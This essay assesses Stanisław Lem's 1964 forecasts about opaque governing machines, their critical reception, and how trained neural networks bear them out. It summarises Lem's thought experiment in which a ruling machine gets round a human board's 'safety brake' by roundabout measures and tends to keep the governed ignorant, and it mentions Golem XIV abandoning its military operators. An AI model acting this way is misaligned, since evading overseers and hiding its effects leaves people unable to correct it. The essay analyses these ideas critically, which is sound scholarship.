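# How Stanisław Lem's forecasts about opaque governing machines have fared

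## What Lem forecast in 1964

*Summa Technologiae*, published in Polish in 1964, is a nonfiction book by the novelist Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), whom most readers outside Poland know for *Solaris* (1961). Its title plays on the *Summa Theologiae* of Thomas Aquinas. Lem speculates about the long-term future of technology, on subjects ranging from life elsewhere in the universe to virtual reality and the redesign of the human body. The fourth chapter, "Intelectronics", deals with thinking machines. In six consecutive sections of it, Lem asks what would happen if people built regulating machines that nobody understood and then handed an economy to one.

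Lem came to the question through a worry about science. The number of scientists had been growing exponentially and could not keep doing so, and he expected the growth to slow in thirty to seventy years. After that, a civilisation that wanted to keep learning would need machines to help it think, and he wanted to know what kind of machines they would be.

The full English translation, by Joanna Zylinska, appeared in 2013 and follows the fourth Polish edition, of 1974. Lem had changed the text by then, so a sentence in the English book may not date from 1964. The six sections on regulating machines look early, since Lem treats the thalidomide scandal as recent and President Kennedy's blocked health-care plan as current politics. A later section of the same chapter, "Doubts and Antinomies", cites a journal issue from 1966, so it must be partly newer.

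### The vocabulary of cybernetics

Lem's argument rests on cybernetics, the study of how systems steer themselves. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the word for a general science of control and communication in animals and machines, and brought the subject to the general public in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its action and corrects the next one accordingly. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote a textbook for the field, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), with chapters on "The Black Box", "Requisite Variety" and "Amplifying Regulation", three topics that also appear in Lem.

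A regulator is a device that keeps chosen quantities of a system within limits by reacting to disturbances. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on when the room gets too cold.

A homeostat is a system that reorganises itself to return to balance. For example, when the human body is short of oxygen at high altitude, it breathes faster at once and makes more red blood cells over some weeks. A thermostat cannot reorganise itself, so it goes on switching even if the boiler breaks. Lem uses "homeostat" for almost any autonomous regulator, including one that runs a factory.

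A black box is a device known only by its inputs and outputs. A television set is a black box to most viewers, who know which button brings up which channel but nothing about the circuits. Somebody at the factory does understand the set. Lem uses the term in a stronger sense, for a device whose inner workings nobody knows, including its designer.

### The argument of the chapter

In "Scientific Myths" Lem predicts that nobody will build artificial people and that thinking machines will not revolt. Every young science has its myths, he writes, and cybernetics has inherited the medieval myth of the homunculus, or artificial person. He compares it with the alchemists' gold. Twentieth-century physicists can turn mercury into gold but don't bother, because the same physics led to nuclear energy, which matters far more. He expects the same to happen with the artificial mind. On whether it will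 one day be possible to build an exact electronic copy of a living brain, he writes, "Most certainly it will, but no one is going to do it." Nobody needs artificial people, in his view, and the revolt of the machines is an old satanic myth retold in technical terms. He does allow that machines past some threshold of complexity might show signs of a personality, though a wholly unhuman one, and he expects dangers that his contemporaries could not imagine.

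In "The Intelligence Amplifier", Lem asks how anyone could build a machine more intelligent than its builder. A crane multiplies its driver's strength perhaps a hundredfold, and a machine that did the same for an ordinary mind would have an IQ of 10,000. Lem argues that nobody can program such a machine in the usual way, because the program would already fix the limits of its intelligence. He proposes that engineers work without a plan, assembling a system from parts they do not fully understand, feeding it signals and judging it by its answers. His example is a colony of single-celled organisms that have swallowed iron powder and respond to a magnet. He concedes that trials of this sort had led to no breakthrough and that many cyberneticists disliked them.

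"The Black Box" widens this into a claim about technology as a whole. In a society of bows and hammers, people understood their tools. In an industrial society, no one person understands every device, but each device still has experts who understand it. Lem argues that cybernetics can produce devices that no one understands, since an engineer could build a working regulator without knowing the mathematical function that connects its inputs to its outputs. He denies that such a black box can run on an algorithm, by which he means a fixed recipe that specifies every step in advance. As proof that one can exist, he points to human beings, who can jump a ditch without being able to write down the mechanics of the jump, and who don't know how their own brains work.

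Lem has no method for building black boxes. Nature needed billions of years of trial and error to make its own, and he says he does not know how engineers should begin. He would look to biochemistry, living cells and solid-state engineering.

"The Morality of Homeostats" applies these devices to business. The British cybernetician Stafford Beer had proposed a steel mill that would regulate itself like a living organism, under a board of private owners who would make the general decisions. Lem thinks the board only appears to keep moral decisions out of the machine, because laying off workers or cutting pay for efficiency is already a moral decision. Writing legislation into the regulator would help the workers but might shift the harm to competitors or foreign producers. Lem then imagines several such mills competing, and the resulting problems lead him to a higher type of black box, a "ruling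 machine" that would govern the others.

"The Dangers of Electrocracy", named after Lem's word for rule by machine, is a thought experiment about that device. The ruling machine learns from its mistakes, so a country that installs one goes through economic crises while the machine learns. Even a very experienced machine acts on partial knowledge. Most of the section follows its attempts to slow population growth to protect the standard of living. A human "advisory body" can recognise its first measure and stop it with a "safety brake". The machine then takes a roundabout route, and nobody, including the advisers, can see where its measures lead. At the end, Lem says that he has carried out a *reductio ad absurdum* by accepting the idea of a supreme regulator for the sake of argument and following it until it became unacceptable.

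"Cybernetics and Sociology" gives Lem's three reasons for the failure. First, a regulator cannot suspend the laws of the system it regulates. If the owners of a capitalist economy declare private ownership untouchable, the regulator has few options left, and force may be the only way to keep the system stable. Second, a regulated system works when each part has exactly the information it needs for its own task, but people, unlike cells or gears, want to know where the whole system is going. Third, societies change their goals, so the aims of a society and its regulator may coincide at the start and diverge later. Lem holds that a society cannot hand over the burden of deciding its own fate.

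Lem concludes that machine regulation of social systems is "possible yet undesirable". He accepts black boxes for single economic or administrative tasks, and he wants scientists to use them as models for studying social processes too complex for the unaided mind. He even allows that a society might bring in "cybernetic rulers" with extensive but limited powers over particular domains. But he says the decision itself and the plan of action "should always remain in human hands". He recommends nothing beyond this, and he does not explain how people could keep control of the decision once they depend on the machine's figures to make it.

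Lem acknowledged that many of these ideas came from others. He believed that Ashby was the first to propose the intelligence amplifier as a realistic design. He took the self-regulating steel mill from Beer, and for the unforeseen results of such regulators he cited a chapter that Wiener had added to a new edition of *Cybernetics*. His remark that only a very complex regulator can cope with a very complex system restates what Ashby called requisite variety. The political developments seem to be Lem's own: the progression from competing company regulators to a machine that governs them, that machine's tendency towards "cryptocracy" (rule that keeps from the governed what is being done to them), and the predicament of the advisers who can apply the brake.

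### Six claims

Lem mixed his forecasts with jokes and inventions, but six statements in these sections are specific enough that they could be proved false.

1. Learned opacity: people will build machines by growth and learning instead of from a complete design, nobody will understand how these machines work, and their users will not mind. Lem would be wrong if engineers went on designing every useful machine in detail, if they could readily work out what the grown ones do, or if users turned down machines that nobody could explain.

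2. Blind use of correlations: a regulator of society will exploit statistical connections without any knowledge of causes, and it will harm people without any sign of the harm reaching those in charge. Against this would count regulators that do no such damage, or damage that shows up promptly in the figures they track.

3. Cryptocracy: such a regulator will tend to keep the governed ignorant. Some measures work only while people do not know of them, and the regulator has no use for well-informed subjects. If open systems regulate as well as closed ones, the tendency is not there. If the secrecy always comes from officials with something to hide, it exists but Lem has the wrong culprit.

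4. Failure of the brake: a human board with the power to stop the machine will not know, in most cases, whether to use it. If the board brakes too often, regulation becomes a fiction, and if it brakes too seldom the board is one. The claim fails if human reviewers catch most of the bad decisions and leave the good ones alone.

5. Harm from competing regulators: regulators that work for rival firms will do harm by succeeding at their tasks, and the harm will invite a ruling machine above them. These are two claims in one, and the first can hold without the second. Damage that came only from malfunctions would refute the first half. The second half falls if societies answer the harm with ordinary law, or with nothing.

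6. No revolt and no replacement: thinking machines will not rise against people, nobody will build artificial people, and nobody intends to replace humans in civilisation as a whole. Lem expected machines to replace workers in particular workplaces, so lost jobs do not count against him. Nor does a machine that does damage while carrying out its set task, because he predicted exactly that in claim 2. Machines that worked against their operators for ends that no operator had set would count, and so would a serious project to put machines in humanity's place.

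### Predictions and conditionals

The first and sixth claims are outright predictions. Lem words the first more firmly as "The Black Box" goes on. He begins with what cybernetics is "theoretically capable" of and a situation that "may arise", and a few lines later he writes that neither the designer nor anyone else "will know" how the box works.

The other four are conditional. They describe what would follow if a society handed its regulation to black boxes, and Lem advised against handing over the highest level of it. They can be tested only where that condition holds, so the fact that no country has put a ruling machine over its economy does not by itself confirm or refute anything he wrote about one. The official website of his estate, Lem.pl, describes the book as "not necessarily prophecies" and likens it to a climbing guide to the Alps, whose author does not claim that every climber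 must reach every peak. When Lem suggests that full employment might result in a short tail on every sixth child, he is mocking the idea that designers could list every side effect in advance, so this detail should not be judged as a forecast.

Smaller machines still provide evidence, though it is better for some claims than for others. Lem says that a black box acts on partial knowledge whether it regulates one branch of production or a whole state, so a system that scores patients or benefit claimants bears directly on the second claim. The fifth claim starts at the level of a single firm. Cryptocracy and the failure of the brake are harder to test with smaller machines, because Lem argued for both with the supreme regulator in mind. A welfare office that conceals its methods, or a clerk who approves whatever the screen recommends, resembles his case on a much smaller scale. Such examples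 count only if they share a mechanism with his case, such as a measure that would stop working if people knew about it, and not just a bad outcome.

Lem later loosened the distinction. In "Doubts and Antinomies" he drops the "if" and writes that machine centres for managing production, distribution and research "will emerge and grow". People would check these centres with the help of other machines, and a human controller who worked that way would not be controlling anything; "he only thinks he is". In the mildest version of this future, the machines only advise, but people obey them because they have learned from several painful lessons that the advice was better than their own judgement. This is more pessimistic than "Cybernetics and Sociology", where leaving the decision to humans still sounds like a solution.

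### Three sources of opacity

The first claim needs one more refinement, because a machine can be hard to understand for reasons unrelated to Lem's claim. Jenna Burrell, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three such reasons in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), an article on machine learning. The first is secrecy, where a company or state knows how its system works but will not disclose it. The second is lack of skill, since reading code is a specialist skill that most people affected by a system have never learned. The third is the scale of learned models. A program that has adjusted itself to many examples may combine so many small factors that its method matches no explanation of the kind people give one another, and an expert with the complete code may understand it no better than anyone else.

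The sources of opacity call for different remedies. Disclosure laws deal with secrecy, and education or a hired auditor makes up for a lack of skill, but none of these does much about scale.

Lem describes all three of Burrell's sources of opacity, though he doesn't use those labels. His television viewers lack technical skill. His cryptocracy depends partly on secrecy, although in his strangest case nothing is being withheld, because nobody has the relevant knowledge. The black box in the strong sense is closest to Burrell's third source, and only that kind of opacity is relevant to claim 1. A system that looks mysterious only because its owner keeps the code secret, or because the onlooker cannot program, is not evidence for Lem's forecast.

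Lem contradicts himself on whether people could find out how such a machine works. In "The Black Box" he says that the designer will not know the function chiefly because he will not need to, and not because it would be impossible to find out. A few pages later, in "The Dangers of Electrocracy", he says that no one knows the ruling machine's algorithm "and no one can know it". The first claim implies that people choose to put up with the machine's opacity because they already have its results, and that they could understand it with enough money and patience, which the second claim rules out.

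## How readers have judged the book as foresight

Few readers have discussed that contradiction, or much else in the six sections on regulating machines. People who assess *Summa Technologiae* as foresight usually count how many of its inventions now exist, citing virtual reality and search engines. Lem encouraged this approach in a dispute with a philosopher that began the year the book came out and continued into the 1990s.

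### The quarrel with Kołakowski

The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski reviewed the book in November 1964 in *Twórczość*, then Poland's most important literary monthly. Paweł Majewski traces the dispute from this review onward in *Between an Animal and a Machine* (2018). Kołakowski admitted that he could not evaluate the book properly. He admired its intellectual qualities but complained that Lem had mixed hard information with fantasy so thoroughly that the fantasies sounded like plans for another bridge over the Vistula. He found this funny in a country where people still dreamed of a reliable telephone line from Warsaw to its suburbs.

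Kołakowski noticed the many "maybes" and "ifs" around Lem's predictions but still called him "a brilliant ideologist of scientist technocracy", meaning a person convinced that technology can solve every real human problem. Later admirers, who mean to praise Lem rather than criticize him, have often also seen his conditionals and counted them as predictions anyway.

The charge that Lem was a technocrat is hard to reconcile with his view of the ruling machine. Somebody who expected technology to solve every human problem would welcome a device that ran the economy, and Lem advised against one. Mariusz Leś (2015) defends him on these grounds in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie* ("Summa Technologiae Found in Translation"), citing his statement that every form of homeostasis with a ruling machine is undesirable. Kołakowski still had some grounds for the charge, since Lem maintained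 that the only cure for the terrible effects of technology is another technology, and he saw many uses for lesser black boxes.

In a 1965 discussion of the book in the journal *Studia Filozoficzne*, Lem replied that he was an ideologist of technocracy only as much as a person in a dinghy in the middle of the sea is an ideologist of oars, sail and mast. According to Leś, Wacław Mejbaum's position on black boxes in the same discussion was so radical that Lem saw it as an almost frontal attack on contemporary cybernetics. Mejbaum was thus an early critic of the black box, but the argument seems to have been about whether the science was sound, not about what a society would suffer under such a machine.

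The quarrel revived in 1991, after Kołakowski had reprinted his review in a collection of old essays and newspapers had begun to cover virtual reality. Lem answered with an essay, "Thirty Years Later", in the magazine *Wiedza i Życie*. About half of it consists of excerpts from *Summa*, chosen to show that he had described virtual reality as "phantomatics", his word for using machines to feed a person's senses a complete illusion. Kołakowski had treated that part of the book as pure fiction. In a letter to the magazine, he mocked Lem as a prophet upset at having come too early for fame and fortune, and added that the art of vanity lies in not showing it. By Majewski's account, the two men were now arguing about virtual reality and manners, and no longer about the charge of technocracy, which could have led them to discuss the ruling machine.

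### Lem marks his own work

In *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back*, Paisley Livingston (1996) examined whether virtual reality had proved Lem right. He agreed with Lem on one point of principle, that a philosopher can show that a scenario contradicts itself but has no special authority on what engineers will manage to build. Kołakowski had therefore been in no position to rule phantomatics out. Livingston then asked exactly which statement had come true.

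Lem's phantomatic machine takes over all the senses and responds to every movement, so the person inside cannot tell whether the illusion has ended. Livingston distinguishes a strong thesis, that technology will one day produce this perfect illusion, from a weak one, that it will produce approximations for some of the senses, such as the sight and sound of things other than people. Lem's evidence was a simulated helicopter flight to Seattle, so vivid that the passenger might reach for a real airsickness bag. But he conceded in the same essay that the pictures were still crude enough to recognise as artificial, that no machine could simulate a conversation with a competent human being, and that a full "phantomatic abduction" was "nothing more than a possibility". The equipment of 1991 supported the weak thesis at best. Livingston suspects that the perfect illusion may even be psychologically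 impossible, because what people see depends on what they already know, and a machine that controlled only their sensations would have to allow for that.

An admirer can easily make the same substitution with the governing machines. Lem wrote about a machine in charge of an economy. A program that ranks benefit claims may confirm a much weaker statement, which the admirer can then treat as confirmation of Lem's.

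Lem also retracts an assumption about artificial intelligence in "Thirty Years Later". In the 1960s he had assumed that a machine could easily imitate the talk of ordinary, unoriginal people, so a person trapped in an illusion would have to find a genius to talk to in order to expose it. In 1991 he admitted that he had been too optimistic. Chatbots have since made the original assumption look better than the retraction, so judgments of this forecast have depended on when they were made.

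Lem became more modest about virtual reality a few years later. In an article he collected in *The Mystery of the Chinese Room* (1996), he wrote that the media's enthusiasm had carried him away and that he had "sinned with triumphalism". He now compared his phantomatics to a new Mercedes and the existing equipment to the steam-driven three-wheeler that Nicolas Cugnot built in 1769. Majewski quotes the passage, which comes close to Livingston's criticism.

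Peter Swirski's *The Cassandra Syndrome, or How Not to Be a Prophet* (2022) names two further collections in which Lem assessed his own predictions, *The Megabit Bomb* (1999) and *The Blink of an Eye* (2000). Lem claimed success for autonomous search engines, computing with biological material and the idea that the structure of the brain adapts. He also cited the "trions", crystals that store information, in his early novel *The Magellan Nebula* (1955). He did not mention that people in the novel invent them in the twenty-seventh century, whereas compact discs went on sale within thirty years of its publication. He admitted that the speed of computer development had taken him completely by surprise. By his own account, he had expected convincing machine conversation too early and powerful computers too late.

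Majewski, Livingston and Swirski report successes from these self-assessments, but none concerns a ruling machine, cryptocracy or a human board with a brake. In 1992 Lem called *Summa* "a remarkably successful book" because so much of it had come true. He had already explained this in "Thirty Years Later" by saying he had assumed that engineers would find a gold mine of ideas in biology. Giulio Prisco quotes both remarks in a review for io9, *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae portrays a grim and sober singularity*. The explanation fits Lem's forecast that people would grow machines instead of designing them, but it has no obvious bearing on what happens when a government installs one.

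### The English edition and its reviewers

Lem kept revising the book. According to The New Inquiry's *The Art of Conjecturing*, the second edition appeared in 1964, the third in 1967 and the fourth in 1974. Majewski and Leś both use a 1984 edition, also counted as the fourth, which adds an afterword, "Twenty Years Later". The English edition lacks this afterword and the original opening chapter, "Art and Technology", which Lem cut after the first edition. The Wikipedia article on the book links the cut to Kołakowski's criticism.

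Before 2013, readers of English had only fragments, which Swirski and the German software developer Frank Prengel had translated independently. Prengel's included parts of the chapter on thinking machines. N. Katherine Hayles, an American literary scholar, blames Lem for much of the delay, because he responded to a proposed translation by blustering about whether American translators were up to the task. Lem himself complained that nobody in the West except the Germans had dared to translate the book. He resented the large advance that Howard Rheingold received for a book on virtual reality, and he said George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1998) was decent work published thirty years after his own. Leś, who reports all this, points out that Dyson was developing an essay by Samuel Butler from 1863, about a century before Lem's book.

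Lee Billings recalled in Nautilus in 2014 that he had read the fragments in a San Francisco motel in 2007, during a conference on the coming obsolescence of human beings. The book covered most of the topics he had heard about during the day, but very few of the participants knew of it.

When the full translation came out, its champions introduced it by listing predictions that had come true. Zylinska (2013) gave one such list when she announced the book to a mailing list, and a slightly longer one in her introduction to Lem. *New Scientist* printed another in a May 2013 review, which the website of Lem's estate quotes in *Forgotten Masterwork*. Swirski (2022) is a sceptic but gives much the same list.

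| Credited to Lem | Zylinska, announcement | Zylinska, introduction to Lem | New Scientist | Swirski |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | yes | yes | yes | "artificial emotion" |
| Search engines | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Virtual reality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bionics | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nanotechnology | yes | yes | yes | "nanobots" |
| Failure or limits of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence | no | yes | no | yes |
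| Technological singularity | no | no | yes | no |
| Governing machines | no | no | no | no |

The *New Scientist* reviewer seems to have worked from Zylinska's introduction, so these lists are probably not independent verdicts. Zylinska is surprised at how many things Lem "did get right, or even managed to predict", and the reviewer is amazed at how much he "got right, or even predicted". Both also quote the same description of the book by the biophysicist Peter Butko.

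Prisco matches Lem's coinages with modern counterparts, equating "ariadnology" with what Google does and "cerebromatics" with neuroscience. He fairly adds that Lem imagined something more advanced than today's technology in each case. The gap is very wide for cerebromatics, by which Lem meant the technical alteration of a person's thoughts and character. Prisco also quotes the warning in "Scientific Myths" about dangers that nobody could yet imagine. He compares it with the technological singularity, a point in history past which people can no longer foresee what comes next, but he does not mention the ruling machine. For the background in cybernetics he relies on a review by David Auerbach, who loosely describes the subject as a unified conception of evolution and artificial intelligence.

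Billings comes nearest to discussing Lem's forecast about opaque governing machines. He finds a paradox in the book: to keep control of their fate, people must hand it over to minds far more powerful than their own, which they have made by processes they do not entirely understand. He bases this on Lem's worry that science will outgrow the scientists, and extends the argument to superintelligence. He leaves out Lem's opposite conclusion about governing a society, which was that the decision should stay with people. Unlike almost all other reviewers, he names something Lem may have got wrong. Lem believed that humanity would always strive to improve itself, and could scarcely face the thought that it might settle into complacency and decline.

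Unlike the other reviewers, the one in The New Inquiry addresses the regulation of societies, quoting Lem's remark that rulers who use force to stabilize a society have given up on self-regulation, and that tyranny and fascism arose in this way. The reviewer doubts that accuracy is a good reason to read the book, because a prophecy loses much of its interest once it has come true, and values Lem instead for a novelist's unusual perspective on technology.

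Scholars of science fiction have mostly declined to judge whether Lem's predictions came true. The journal *Science Fiction Studies* published four articles on the translation in 2013. Hayles looks for ideas in *Summa* that nobody has yet taken up seriously, and for ways it helps explain Lem's comic stories in *The Cyberiad*. David Wittenberg argues that Lem never decides how technological evolution relates to biological evolution, and that this indecision may be central to the book. He hears several voices in it, some of them satirical, that disagree with one another. If he is right, anyone who judges a sentence as Lem's prediction must first decide which voice is speaking. Istvan Csicsery-Ronay traces the book's themes into two later novels, *His Master's Voice* (1968) and *Golem XIV* (1981).

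The fourth contributor, Paweł Frelik, finds the book "severely compromised by its complete lack of attention" to the social, economic and political setting of technology. Leś and Majewski see a similar gap, so there is some support for this as a judgement on the whole book. Still, the claim is strange, because Lem discusses sackings, wage cuts, private ownership and the use of force to stabilise an economy. Frelik, a specialist, makes the claim without qualification, which suggests that readers have given little weight to the pages on regulators.

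### Readings in the age of chatbots

Artificial intelligence has since brought new readers, including Bogna Konior, who wrote "The Gnostic Machine" (2023), and Rivka Galchen, who wrote "Thinking About A.I. with Stanisław Lem" (2024). Tom Brown lists both pieces in the bibliography of an April 2026 essay.

Bogna Konior, in *Existential Technologies*, reads *Summa* as an account of broad tendencies rather than guesses about particular tools. She cites Lem's joke that a caveman asked about the technology of the future would expect huge and magnificently hewn stones. She also uses the book to argue against the philosopher William MacAskill, who urges people to act now for the benefit of distant generations. She says MacAskill assumes that people can tell which technologies will turn out well, while Lem thought that people almost never fully know what they are doing. Reading the book for tendencies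 is faithful to much of it, but also makes Lem nearly impossible to refute, because a tendency with no date or device attached can always appear later. Konior mentions cryptocracy only in passing, as an example of leaving too much responsibility to machines. Lem used the word more narrowly, to mean keeping the governed ignorant, and whether that has happened can be checked.

Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, presents Lem as a forerunner of deep learning. He writes that Lem "was convinced" that people would evolve machine intelligence instead of designing it, but in the first passage he quotes as evidence, Lem calls the approach "only a hypothetical possibility" for the time being. Brown is right that Lem grew more confident as he went on, but Brown reports no failed forecasts. His quotations from the chapter also skip from page 98, where Lem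 explains that human beings are themselves black boxes, to page 130. He quotes nothing from pages 99 to 111, where Lem discusses the steel mill, the ruling machine and the helpless advisers.

He then turns to *Golem XIV*, in which a military supercomputer loses interest in the Pentagon and lectures humanity on its defects. Wojciech Orliński (2026) relies on the same novel in *AI, czyli scenariusze końca świata* ("AI, or Scenarios for the End of the World"), published in the Polish weekly *Polityka* on 29 September. He argues that Lem described long ago how artificial intelligence could kill everyone. The machine's lectures are set at about the present date. Orliński warns that Lem meant much of his fiction as a joke, such as a story about increasingly intelligent washing machines, but he counts *Golem XIV* among the minority of works in which Lem seriously tried to predict the future. If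 so, the novel has to be reconciled with Lem's essays, in which he ruled out a revolt of the machines.

Orliński also supposes that today's warnings owe something to Lem, because Lem is popular in Silicon Valley and some leading researchers are Poles. Billings's experience in 2007 is evidence against an early influence. Lem's admirers there may have read him since, and his novels have always had more readers than *Summa*.

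### Hits without a denominator

Swirski makes the most developed case against treating Lem as a prophet. He starts with the American editor Hugo Gernsback, who predicted in 1927 that within twenty years planes would fly from New York to Paris in twelve hours and television would transform daily life. In the same article, he also expected the end of cancer and the wireless transmission of electric power. Swirski compares this method to spraying a distant target with an inaccurate machine gun. Some of the bullets will hit, and afterwards the forecaster or his admirers point to the holes near the centre.

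As a remedy, he proposes publishing a series of unambiguous predictions with deadlines and waiting to see whether they come true. To show what goes wrong otherwise, he predicts that by the year 1,002,022 humanity will have explored all the planets of the solar system and will still keep pets. Few of Lem's forecasts are both unambiguous and tied to a deadline. Leś describes *Summa* as futurology that reaches far beyond any particular date, and cites Lem's recurring disclaimer that a phenomenon's structure matters more to him than its probability.

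Swirski's evidence is weaker than his argument. He complains that no futurologist foresaw an Argentine company that clones polo ponies, but no forecast could be expected to be that detailed. Nearly all the errors he finds in Lem come from the fiction. They include an 800-storey tower in *The Futurological Congress* whose storeys would each have to be over twelve metres high, and a mistake in binary arithmetic. For *Summa* he lists successes and no failures. Neither the sceptic nor the enthusiasts say how many forecasts the book contains.

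Lem's successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many forecasts he made. Six correct forecasts would be remarkable out of ten but not out of two hundred. A fair assessment also needs a base rate, which is how often other people's forecasts of the same kind come true. Nobody discussed here provides one for Lem.

Konior's survey of the book gives some idea of how many forecasts Lem's successes should be counted against. She lists thirteen groups of possible developments, including contact with alien intelligence, the manipulation of people's characters, the cloning of persons and splitting of consciousness, and the creation of whole worlds with beings in them. Phantomatics shares a chapter with several of these, but reviewers cite it because headsets exist and say less about the others. In the following chapter, Lem proposes to farm information by breeding theories much as evolution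 breeds organisms, with the genes of microbes standing for the theories. Reviewers list search engines among his successes but leave out this scheme. Lem set no deadline for it, so it hasn't failed either, and a strict count would leave most of the book undecided for the same reason.

Some admirers also count predictions in Lem's novels. When critics complain that *Summa* does not foresee the internet, these admirers reply that Lem put a global information network in a 1961 novel. In *Сумма технологий, дефицит разума* ("Summa of Technologies, Deficit of Reason"), an article for Lem's 105th birthday in September 2026, the film critic Alexei Rosovetsky credits him with predicting the internet, but adds that Lem denied having written a book of prophecies. Counting the novels gives Lem far more chances to be right. But Swirski observes that if the novels' misses, such as the nonexistent planet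 Solaris, counted too, Lem's record would collapse.

English readers who marvel at the accuracy of *Summa* are judging a book that had already been selected from the many speculations about the future made in the 1960s. A publisher has little reason to bring out a fifty-year-old book of forecasts that all failed, and Zylinska's announcement suggests that the apparent successes were part of the appeal. They were not the only reason to publish it, since Lem was a famous novelist and a German translation had long existed. Readers who turn to the machine chapter in 2026 because artificial intelligence is in the news are also selecting what to judge. It helps to test the failures along with the successes in a continuous run of pages, but those pages are still chosen with hindsight.

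A forecast that comes true is also weaker evidence of one person's judgement if many people had the same idea. As other treatments of artificial realities, Livingston mentions Plato's cave and Adolfo Bioy Casares's novel *The Invention of Morel*, and Leś adds a 1935 story by Stanley Weinbaum and Daniel Galouye's *Simulacron-3*, which came out in the same year as *Summa*. Among the ideas about regulating machines, the political sequel to Beer's steel mill is more clearly Lem's own, so he can more clearly be credited with foresight if it is right and blamed if it is wrong.

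### A portrait of central planning?

Lem may never have meant the sequel as a forecast. He wrote under communist censorship, and a single authority that oversees and corrects every enterprise looks much more like a state planning office than like anything in a capitalist economy. Although the economy in his example is capitalist, he could have been describing Poland under a foreign name.

None of the critics above quite argues this, though two come close. The reviewer in The New Inquiry hears polemical undertones in Lem's insistence that the future escapes the control of its would-be architects, and connects them with his life under the Nazi occupation and the communist state. Leś notes that Lem warned against the bureaucratisation of power in *Dialogi* (1957), his earlier book on cybernetics, and against its mechanisation in *Summa*, and these are easy to read as a single warning.

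Other evidence counts against a hidden meaning. Lem took the capitalist setting from Beer, who had designed his steel mill for private owners. Frelik, as Leś quotes him, thinks Lem preferred to express his political sympathies in fiction. Lem also openly extended his verdict to every form of regulation by a ruling machine, so he had little left to hide in code. A defender of the allegory could answer that the sentence got past the censor because the examples around it were capitalist. These readings don't settle whether Lem intended a hidden meaning.

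If Lem was drawing on the state around him, he deserves less credit for predicting cryptocracy, because he had watched a government keep people ignorant before he imagined a machine doing so. A secretive computer system would then repeat something old more than it would fulfil a forecast. The comparison would also weaken his theory that regulation itself produces secrecy, since planning offices hid their figures because officials had something to protect.

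## Trained neural networks: machines nobody designed in detail

Lem's first claim, learned opacity, is about engineering, so it does not depend on his view of planning offices. Engineers now train neural networks instead of designing them in detail, and these networks support some parts of his reasoning much better than others.

### Jumping the ditch

Lem wanted engineers to work without a program, since a program would limit a machine to what its author understands. He compared the engineers of his day to a man who refuses to jump over a ditch until he has measured the local gravity, the strength of his muscles and the control processes in his cerebellum. An engineer of the new school would simply jump, and if he landed on the other side, he would have solved the problem.

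The jumper cannot write down the mathematics of his jump, although his brain must in some sense carry it out. Lem's explanation is that one part of the brain controls the jump and another handles symbols. Nerves and muscles work with wordless signals, so writing out the mathematics would mean translating back and forth between signals and symbols. Lem wanted his intelligence amplifier to skip this translation. It should not "formalize, constitute, or verbalize anything", only turn inputs into solutions as directly as the jumper's nerves do.

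Lem saw nothing sinister in the resulting ignorance. Evolution gave people the ability to think but not an understanding of how they do it, because that understanding would not have helped them survive. If people now want that knowledge, he writes, "then we must gain it ourselves".

### How a network learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, done in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple rule to each total, such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. Engineers decide how many layers there are, how large they are and how they connect, but not the weights, which start out random.

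A training program then sets the weights by repeating a short loop:

1. It gives the network an example with a known right answer, and the network computes an output from its current weights.
2. A formula called the loss turns the gap between the output and the right answer into one number, which is larger when the output is worse.
3. Calculus shows, for every weight separately, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Engineers call this list of slopes the gradient.
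4. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. In the simplest version, the new weight is w − η × (∂L/∂w), where w is the old weight, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step.

For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the word or word fragment that comes next. The engineers need only examples and a way to measure errors. The loop then finds weights that work, so nobody has to know how to do the task.

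After training, engineers can print every weight in a neural network and repeat any of its calculations. Observers of the black box in classical cybernetics had much less access because, as *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) points out, they could not take it apart. Even with full access, a neural network's makers usually cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. They can list the billions of multiplications that led to the answer, but the list does not show which facts mattered or what would have changed the result.

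Researchers also cannot label the parts of a trained network one at a time, because a typical neuron in a language model takes part in several seemingly unrelated jobs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study by the AI company Anthropic of one of its own models. Researchers suspect this happens partly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

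Older programs were easier to question. In *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo describe MYCIN, which helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs by applying explicit rules. If a doctor asked for the reasoning behind its advice, it could display the rules it had used because people had written them. A learned model usually has no such rules. Researchers therefore often fit a second, simpler model that approximates the first and explain the simpler one instead, and the most popular methods often lack rigorous guarantees.

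### What the forecast got right and wrong

Lem was right on the central point, that opacity would come from learning. Lindsey and colleagues use his analogy with evolution, whose basic principles are simple but have produced intricate organisms. They write that simple training algorithms have likewise produced language models with mechanisms that appear quite complex.

Lem also said that a black box put in the same situation twice might behave differently. He was right about chatbots, which do this all the time. In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) warn other critics of AI against building a case on one exchange, because the same prompt may bring a different answer the next time. But Lem was wrong about the cause. He thought that such variation came with complexity, as it does in brains and societies. In a chatbot, the network computes a probability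 for each possible next word, and the software around it then picks one partly at random. Most of the variation goes away if the operator always takes the most likely word.

Lem's interest in perceptrons has also aged well, though Brown overstates this by calling the passage astounding. Perceptrons were early learning machines, which Brown credits to the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and describes as forerunners of today's networks. Lem writes that they consist of imitation neurons with random connections, that they learn to recognise digits and letters, and that better ones might read whole texts and bring people closer to understanding intuition. These machines already existed, so he was reporting on them and saying they had promise. The main practical benefit he names is saving operators from having to translate each task into machine language. Perceptrons are also missing from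 his list, more than forty pages earlier in "The Black Box", of places where engineers should look for a regulator nobody understands.

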